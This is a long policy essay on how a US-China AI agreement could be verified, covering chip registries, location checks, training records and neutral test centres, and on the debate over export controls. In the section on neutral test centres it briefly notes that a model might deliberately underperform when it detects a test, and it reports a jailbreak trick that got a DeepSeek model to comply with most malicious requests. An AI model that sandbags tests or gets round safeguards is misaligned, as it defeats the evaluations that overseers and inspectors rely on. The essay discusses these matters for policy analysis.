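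The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because satellites could easily miss mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. American officials later proposed inspecting a single missile plant, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

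### What an inspector of AI would need to see

AI is harder to inspect than battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty to two features of a technology. Inspectors have to examine a technology closely if its military and civilian uses look alike, and doing so will also reveal many unrelated secrets if armies and businesses use it widely. AI chips have both features, since the same chip can train a chatbot or help plan an air campaign.

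To check a cap on training, an inspector would first need to know how many chips a country has and where they are. A complete list would reveal how much computing power its armed forces and spies have, and an enemy could use it to choose which buildings to bomb. The inspector would then need to know what the chips are doing, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a new model. Records of that work could reveal the training methods that companies guard most closely. If the agreement also required safety tests, someone would have to run the model. An inspector with a copy could steal it, and the test results alone could show which of the inspector's computer networks the model can break into.

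*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers made their declared models as they claim, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because checking smaller ones would be far more intrusive.

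### Declared data centres and hidden ones

The simplest proposal is for each country to declare its large data centres and let inspectors visit them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and judges that governments could use inspections now. Inspectors can verify that the declared chips are in the building on the day they visit, but they cannot watch every site continuously. A country could also move chips before an announced visit or leave a site off its list.

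*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes finding unlisted sites as the hardest part. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so satellites can usually spot it. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to 10,000 chips comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

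How much hidden chips matter depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would cap a single training run at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100 chips and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed. At about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, they would break the lowest cap in about three days but need about eight years to break the highest. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high cap fairly well, but not a low one. If the country hid 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but cannot rule out, it could break the highest cap in about ten months. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to lower the cap over time to keep covering the same dangers.

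### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its movements from the factory to its destruction. This would show how many chips exist and who should have them, so inspectors could ask about any that were missing. Thieves or smugglers could still divert chips in transit, and a factory outside the system could make unregistered chips. Ansari thinks engineers could build a registry soon without fundamental research.

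Starting to track AI chips now would leave a gap for those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for.

A location check tests whether a chip is at its registered location. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer but could not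 make the signal travel faster.

The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing. Someone who extracted the secret key could make another device respond in the chip's place, and a chip that is never online cannot respond. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that could use signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

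### Records of training runs

An inspector could check what the chips are doing by asking a developer to prove how it trained a model. During training, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model and record which data came next. It would give the inspector only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. The inspector could later pick a few stretches of training at random and have a computer repeat them. If repeating a stretch from one saved copy produced the next copy, the developer had probably described that stretch honestly.

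Random checks can cover a very long record. If one entry in a thousand is false, the chance of finding at least one false entry among 3,200 random checks is

1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96 percent

A dishonest developer might instead invent data that passes the test. Computers also do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, which a cheater could exploit. Ansari thinks the method still needs research.

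Accurate records of one training run do not prove that the developer used the chips for nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask it to send selected pieces to a secure facility for checking. The developer might still train a secret model there but could not easily get it out of the data centre through the monitored cables.

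The proposal also addresses the problem of who makes the device. A rival could hide a flaw in a processor that even an expert might not find, and nobody could repair it once the chip was in use, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. A simple piece of glass would split the light carrying signals to the inspector, giving the developer a copy of every signal to confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device is still a design, but the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Someone would also have to guard the building against hidden cables and radios.

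### Tests on neutral hardware

The two governments could also build a small computing centre that neither controls alone. A developer would bring its model there in encrypted form, the inspector would bring the tests, and only an agreed result would leave the building. The result might be as short as "passed" or "failed", like the signal from the missile sensor of 1987. The inspector could then learn, without obtaining the model, whether it can help design a pathogen.

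The test would prove something only about the model that the developer brought. The developer could bring a weaker model and withhold the dangerous one, unless training records and hashes linked the tested model to the one in use. A model might also deliberately perform badly when it detects a test. Baker and colleagues list building such centres among the remaining tasks.

Both sides would also have to accept the chips inside the centre. American officials would hardly trust Huawei's chips, and China has publicly questioned the safety of Nvidia's. The two sides could use older chips whose designs both had examined, but American companies would then have to show Chinese engineers technology that they cannot now share without a licence.

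### How export controls help and hurt

Export controls and verification both depend on there being few companies that make advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore count production at a few sites. American licensing also creates records of who bought which chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

The Chip Security Act, part of the pending defence bill, would add to those records. A 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose other methods, including visits to the buyer's data centre. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text describes these visits only as "periodic". A buyer who knew when inspectors were coming could move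 the chips beforehand.

Nvidia apparently thinks chip tracking is possible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and trained physicist who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and in March an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirements potentially infeasible.

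But the controls also encourage people to hide chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a strong reason not to declare them, even if it doesn't intend to break a limit on training, because declaring them could expose its suppliers to prosecution and put the company on the Entity List. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for such chips, which American officials would find hard to defend while prosecuting the smugglers.

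The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, and neither American sales records nor American location checks cover those. Ansari warns that, before verification is ready, governments may lose the advantage of having so few chipmakers. Developing chips with meters and proofs of training built in could take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough data centres might take another four years.

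Some supporters of the controls may see less need for verification. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong chip controls and well-protected models preserved the American lead. Such a lead would make an agreement less urgent for the United States, but it would not help American officials find out what China was training.

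### China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20

China showed how it might react to American chip tracking when its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" was mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Foster and a Republican colleague had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", and that Nvidia said its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

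The regulator published no evidence that the H20 could track its users or shut itself down. China was also discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips for industrial reasons, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext. The fear is still reasonable, because if an American company can update the software that reports a chip's location, a Chinese bank cannot easily rule out a later update that disables the chip. Some American proposals would disable chips that cannot prove their location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has also warned American lawmakers that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips.

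American enforcement is also one-sided. The Chip Security Act would track chips abroad but not those in American data centres. An agreement between equals would have to cover both countries' chips, and China would want its own way to confirm the readings. Engineers could adapt the same signal-delay method for this, with servers run by both governments and no shut-off function. Some researchers have proposed keeping the shut-off but requiring several governments to approve its use. Ansari expects many countries to object if a single authority could disable their chips, and notes that nobody has designed a shared shut-off in detail.

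### Would an agreement be impossible to verify?

Chris McGuire handled arms control with Russia at the State Department and later AI policy towards China in Biden's White House. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he doubts that China would accept meaningful limits on its AI, and argues that any agreement "would be impossible to verify" even if it did.

McGuire is largely right about a strict agreement signed today. Governments could not reliably find a hidden data centre with a few thousand chips, prove that a known one had done no secret training or test a rival's best model without seeing it. The most readily available source of evidence is people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using spies, but they admit that nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state. A Chinese engineer,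 for example, would take an enormous risk by reporting a secret military project to foreigners.

However, verification would not be "impossible" for every agreement. If the two governments set a very high cap on training, satellites and sales records would make the cap hard, though not impossible, to break in secret. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies this year, which limits how much it could hide by making its own chips. McGuire also expects that if the United States widened its lead, China would keep an agreement for fear that superior American models would detect violations. If so, better technology could solve the verification problem, and McGuire's stronger objection is that China does not want to be bound.

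McGuire cites the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963 as examples of what rivals can agree to after a frightening crisis. Neither needed inspectors. The test ban avoided the need for them by leaving out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. A similar AI agreement might limit the size of new data centres and exempt smaller ones. This would be easier to check than a limit on training, though developers could evade it by splitting a training run among several sites.

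At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, then create systems to verify one another's commitments, and then build a global alert system, Roytburg reported. The United States and China have started with the alerts instead, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents. They could do this without verification because a warning also helps the country that sends it.

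### What governments can agree without inspectors

Some promises need no monitoring. If a country would lose more by cheating than it can expect to gain, the right side of Coe and Vaynman's inequality is negative, and the country will keep its promise even if nobody is watching. This is probably true of agreements on what counts as an AI incident, and of promises to name the officials who answer a call and to publish methods for protecting models from theft. It is probably also true of a promise to stop terrorists from using AI, because neither government wants them to succeed.

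Inspections can also add little when a promise is too hard to check. Amodei's example of a small agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A government laboratory might break it with only a few dozen chips, and counting data centres would not reveal that. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. A ban on AI-designed weapons would still give governments a shared reason to act against terrorists, but it would offer little protection from a state that wanted such weapons.

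Governments can partly check promises about models that developers release to the public. If China promised that its companies would not publish models that help people build biological weapons, American experts could download and test each new model. China would find it harder to check closed American models. The United States could offer Chinese testers limited access through a neutral centre, but it would have to decide whether reassuring China was worth the risk of what the testers might learn about an American model.

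## Should the controls be tightened, traded or left alone while the talks go on?

The United States could pursue the agreements that need no inspectors while keeping its chip controls as they are, because China would gain from those agreements too. Limits on AI development are harder to agree on, and specialists disagree about what to do with the controls in the meantime. Some want to tighten them until China has a reason to accept limits. Others would trade them for a safety agreement, and still others would keep them out of the talks permanently.

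### Tighten the controls and talk only about safety

Chris McGuire doubts that anyone could verify an AI agreement with China, but he still favours talks. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argued that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using dangerous models, and therefore treat safety talks as a way to get technology. He said the United States could loosen the controls and hope that China behaved well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, or tighten the controls to widen its lead. He called the last option "maximum pressure" and the only responsible choice.

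McGuire does not expect China to accept one-sided limits under pressure. He thinks that if China were far enough behind, it would be worried enough about American models to accept limits on its own in exchange for even modest limits on them. Until then, he wants the talks to cover only safety while the United States closes the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published as the summit began, argues that a close race makes AI more dangerous on both sides. If Chinese developers are just behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects the talks to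 go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the leading 13 had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation to Geneva in 2024, now works for Anthropic. He told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025).

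When the Trump administration was preparing to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Amodei's essays on slowing AI development take this position. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it learning to control the models. But he wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows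 down. The essay asked the American government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the new incident channel and described the third step as coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

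Chinese critics see a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, Stan reported. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the controls, which is a good reason to check its figures but doesn't make its argument wrong.

A harder problem for Amodei's plan is that it asks China to slow down while China is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if the United States would hold back once China agreed, so the United States would have to treat at least some of its restrictions as negotiable.

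### Trade the controls for a safety agreement

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He began to doubt them when DeepSeek released a strong model two years later, and his doubts grew during an eight-day book tour of China in 2026. He told The Wire China that the researchers and executives he met there raised AI safety without prompting, although his friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and said loosening them to get a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering".

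Mallaby distinguishes the danger that China will use AI against the United States from the danger that criminals and terrorists will use it against everyone. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations debate with McGuire, he argued that Biden's officials had to choose which danger to put first, because China would not help keep the technology from others while the United States was denying China chips. He wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to follow, since only the United States and China could build such models without outside help. An American ban on open models would achieve little by itself, because anyone could download a Chinese one.

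McGuire agreed that powerful open models are dangerous but saw no need to offer China anything in return for its help. He thought China should cooperate out of self-interest, since no government wants people to have a model that makes biological weapons easy to build. He added that the best open models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers also slows the spread of dangerous models.

McGuire's point about shared interests is convincing for biological weapons, but less so for open models in general. Chinese companies would lose foreign users if they stopped publishing their models, so China might well want compensation, though perhaps less than it once would have. Mallaby met one Chinese chief executive who was unsure how much longer the company could publish its models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers already seem to be keeping their best models private.

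Mallaby acknowledges the limits of his evidence. He had about 30 conversations, and his Chinese translator warned him that concern about safety was an "elite conversation" and that the Communist Party mostly wanted to accelerate AI development. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he isn't certain that China would agree to a deal.

### Keep bargaining out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep more than the controls out of the talks. They think experts should only exchange methods for dealing with a short list of dangers, and contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. The two governments would not negotiate or aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Nor would the United States press China to restrict its open models, whereas Mallaby would offer chips in return for those restrictions.

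MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" steps from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Each government tests models or restrains developers for its own reasons, without making its steps conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example to follow. Both governments already wanted humans to control the decision to use these weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

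Parallel steps cannot produce a cap on training that each country would accept only if the other did too. But they could achieve more than the two governments would without talking, because information can change what a government wants. For example, a Chinese regulator who learned how American testers had got dangerous answers from a model might order the same test for Chinese models.

Keeping the subjects apart also lets people who disagree about chips support the same talks. MacCarthy and Schonander favour looser controls and McGuire wants tighter ones, but all three would leave the controls out of the AI dialogue. Scott Singer, another Carnegie researcher, takes a similar view in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He rejects any deal of "chips for safety" but thinks talks on extreme risks have better prospects than in 2024, because Chinese institutions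 now take these risks more seriously. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the lab's results similar to his company's.

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, supports the talks for a different reason. She said they give the United States "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can read such remarks and may respond by sending experts who reveal little.

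### What tightening could do to technical talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, warned that Anthropic's approach could damage the safety talks the company hopes for. He wrote that it had not explained why those talks would survive "sharper competitive denial", according to Domino Theory. He also objected to Anthropic publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition, which he wrote "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

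Triolo has higher hopes for the dialogue than MacCarthy and Schonander do. He thinks it could produce a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. His view therefore implies a greater loss if the talks went badly.

Events since May have not matched the gloomiest version of his warning. China accepted the incident channel in September despite the American accusations of distillation. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the Nvidia scandal had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy predicted that the dialogue would continue, and the two presidents did discuss AI at the summit.

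But Triolo was writing about technical experts, and presidents can meet while their experts say very little to each other. The incident channel still has no published details, which may be due to suspicion or to ordinary slowness. Triolo's fear will look exaggerated if engineers from both countries exchange test methods in 2027 despite the new controls, and justified if Chinese experts stop coming to the talks or come only to complain about chips.

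### Would a wider lead make China more willing to accept limits?

Bessent's view that the American lead brought China to the talks gives McGuire's theory some support. But China had agreed only to talk. Bessent was also comparing an American lead with a Chinese one, and that comparison doesn't show whether a two-year lead would work better than an eight-month lead.

Another problem with McGuire's theory is that the United States would have to accept limits too. A wider American lead might make China more interested in limits on both countries, but it would also leave the United States with less to gain from them. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails when the lead was a matter of months, and a president with a two-year lead could be even more reluctant.

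The nuclear record does not support McGuire either. China stayed out of nuclear arms control when its arsenal was a small fraction of the American one. The Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban while it was far behind, but it accepted limits on its missiles only after it had largely caught up. This suggests that a weaker country will agree to communication channels and bans on particular acts sooner than to a cap that would keep it weaker.

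Being behind in AI could be harder to accept than being behind in nuclear weapons, since a country with only a few hundred warheads can still deter an attack. If American models became good enough to break into China's military networks at will, Chinese leaders might feel much less secure and be more eager for limits. But they might also steal more technology or hide more of their own work. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and supporters of maximum pressure have not answered in much detail.

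The November rule on remote computing and the pending defence bill may test McGuire's case. That case would be much stronger if the gap grew to a year or more and Chinese officials then began proposing limits on both countries, and weaker if they responded with mineral restrictions and greater secrecy. A serious AI accident would make the result harder to interpret, because fear can also bring governments together, as it seems to have done in September.

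### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he feared a race most if the United States and China were equally matched. On this view, a larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work. If American developers are eight months ahead and spend six months on safety alone while Chinese developers keep improving their models, the lead shrinks to about two months. With a 24-month lead, they could spend a year on safety and still be a year ahead. The lead might shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers who copy American models would have fewer new ones to copy.

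*America First*, from the Substack newsletter mtslive, extends this reasoning by asking whether the United States could slow down alone if no other country can produce a frontier model. The United States could then make its own companies more careful without an agreement with China, but it would still need one to influence what Chinese companies did when they reached the same abilities.

But a lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other. OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still fear losing customers to Anthropic next month. Amodei's second step is meant to address this, but he acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The existing lead has not slowed American developers much. Amodei says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, as models increasingly help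 build their successors.

A lead can also give defenders time, even if nobody slows down. If an American company privately develops a model that finds software flaws, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one eight months later, defenders have eight months to use the first model to fix the flaws. A two-year lead would give them three times as long. This benefit depends on the American company keeping its model away from attackers, and it only delays the danger. Mallaby would say an agreement not to publish such models is the only lasting solution.

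Anthropic's argument would gain a lot of support if American companies tested models for longer as Chinese rivals fell behind, or if Congress passed the speed limits that Amodei proposes. The argument would be weaker if the controls only led those companies to release stronger models sooner.

### How far do the controls set China back?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only months behind.

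| Estimate | What it compares | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The best American and Chinese models in May 2026 | McGuire gives none |
| 7 months on average since 2023 | The dates when American and Chinese models reached the same level | Epoch AI combines many test scores into one scale |
| 2 percent | Chinese and American production of AI computing power in 2026 | McGuire gives none |
| 4 percent | Huawei's and Nvidia's production of AI computing power in 2026 | McGuire makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output |
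| 7 percent | One of China's largest AI data centres and the world's largest | Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each site |

Anthropic cites the same 4 percent and expects it to fall to 2 percent in 2027. Its source is an analysis of the two companies' plans that may well be McGuire's, so the figures are probably not independent evidence. The production figures also leave out American chips that Chinese companies already own, have smuggled in or rent abroad.

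Epoch AI's last figure comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), which compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites cannot show each country's total computing power, but it gives an idea of how much a single developer could use for one large training run.

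A simple calculation shows how a large gap in computing power can produce a small gap between models. Suppose a Chinese developer has one-fourteenth of its American rival's computing power, about the ratio between those two sites. Suppose also, with invented rates, that both developers triple their computing power each year, and that better methods, available to both, cut the computing power needed for a given ability to one-sixth each year. What each developer can achieve then grows as if its computing power were multiplied by 3 × 6 = 18 a year. The Chinese developer reaches the present American level after *t* years, where

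18<sup>*t*</sup> = 14, so *t* ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months

If the controls stopped the Chinese developer's computing power from growing at all, it could advance only through better methods. Then 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 14, and it would need about 18 months. The lead would keep growing after that.

McGuire predicts that much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. The calculation suggests this is possible if the United States can nearly halt the growth of China's computing power, including growth from chips China makes itself, or stop new methods from spreading. Holding China to the same fraction of American computing power would not widen the lead.

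None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind China would be without them. The controls account for the whole gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level, but for only perhaps three months of it if they would have been five months behind anyway. A written answer to a House committee (U.S. Congress, 2025) argued for tighter controls by citing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. But Liang was describing less efficient training methods and use of data when he gave that estimate in a 2024 interview, and more chips would not directly fix those problems. He also complained in the interview about the ban on advanced chips.

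Other Chinese executives have said they are short of computing power. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". Such statements are useful evidence, though executives who want permission to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and Chinese officials, who say the controls are futile, have a reason to play it down.

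China shows signs of catching up in chipmaking. In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, as Brussels Report recounts. The machine had not yet made a working chip. When Mallaby visited Huawei, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told him that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them. McGuire replied in their debate that Huawei cannot make enough chips. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so more of them fail in production. By his reading of Huawei's own plans, Nvidia's best chip will go from about five times better than Huawei's to 17 times better within two years.

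Mallaby also doubts that a lead of a few months matters much, because companies and armies can take longer than that to put a new model to use. A country that adopts AI faster could therefore come out ahead even with slightly weaker models. McGuire accepts that adoption matters but thinks faster adoption could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months.

McGuire also predicts that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the United States supplies it. The November rule will cut off much of the rented computing power that made the controls hard to judge. If Chinese models are still about eight months behind in 2028, Mallaby will have been right that the controls achieve little, especially if developers trained those models on Chinese chips. If the gap has grown to 18 months, it will be hard to deny that the controls work.

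### Can the United States take a concession back?

McGuire pointed out in the same debate that some concessions are easier to reverse than others. If the United States sold China chips and later stopped, McGuire thought the change would take a few years to have its full effect. If Chinese companies rented the same chips from an American cloud provider instead, the provider could cut off their access at any time.

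Mallaby asked how a provider could shut off access for Chinese developers if it did not know which customers were Chinese, since developers can rent through front companies. Shutting off access also cannot take back a model that a company has already trained on rented chips and copied to its own computers.

Exports of chipmaking machines are harder to reverse than exports of chips. The machines can run for decades, and engineers learn from working with them. The United States and its allies could stop supplying parts and repairs, but that would disable the machines slowly and unevenly. Permission for future chip sales is much easier to withdraw, as the United States showed with Nvidia's H20 in 2025.

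The same flexibility makes a concession less valuable to China because, as MacCarthy argues, Chinese officials do not want to depend on American chips. Rented computing power would be the safest concession for the United States to offer, but probably one of the least attractive to China. American negotiators may therefore have nothing they can safely offer that would persuade China to accept a serious limit.

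China's promises can also fail irreversibly. If China agreed to keep dangerous models private in return for rented computing power, and a Chinese company then published one, the United States could cut off the computing power the same day but could not recall the model from everyone who had downloaded it.

Tightening the controls can have permanent effects too. As Chinese companies rewrite their software for Huawei's chips and Huawei expands its production, those companies need Nvidia less, and a later American offer of chips will be worth less to them. This gives anyone who wants to trade the controls one day a reason not to wait too long, unless they think, as Sullivan does, that China would have built its own industry anyway.

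The November rule should show whether rented computing power could be a reversible concession, because data centres will have to identify their customers to comply. If they can do this reliably, the United States could offer limited amounts of computing power and withdraw it if China broke a promise. If investigators keep finding Chinese developers behind front companies, Mallaby's doubt will have been justified, and rented chips will be nearly as hard to take back as chips China has bought.
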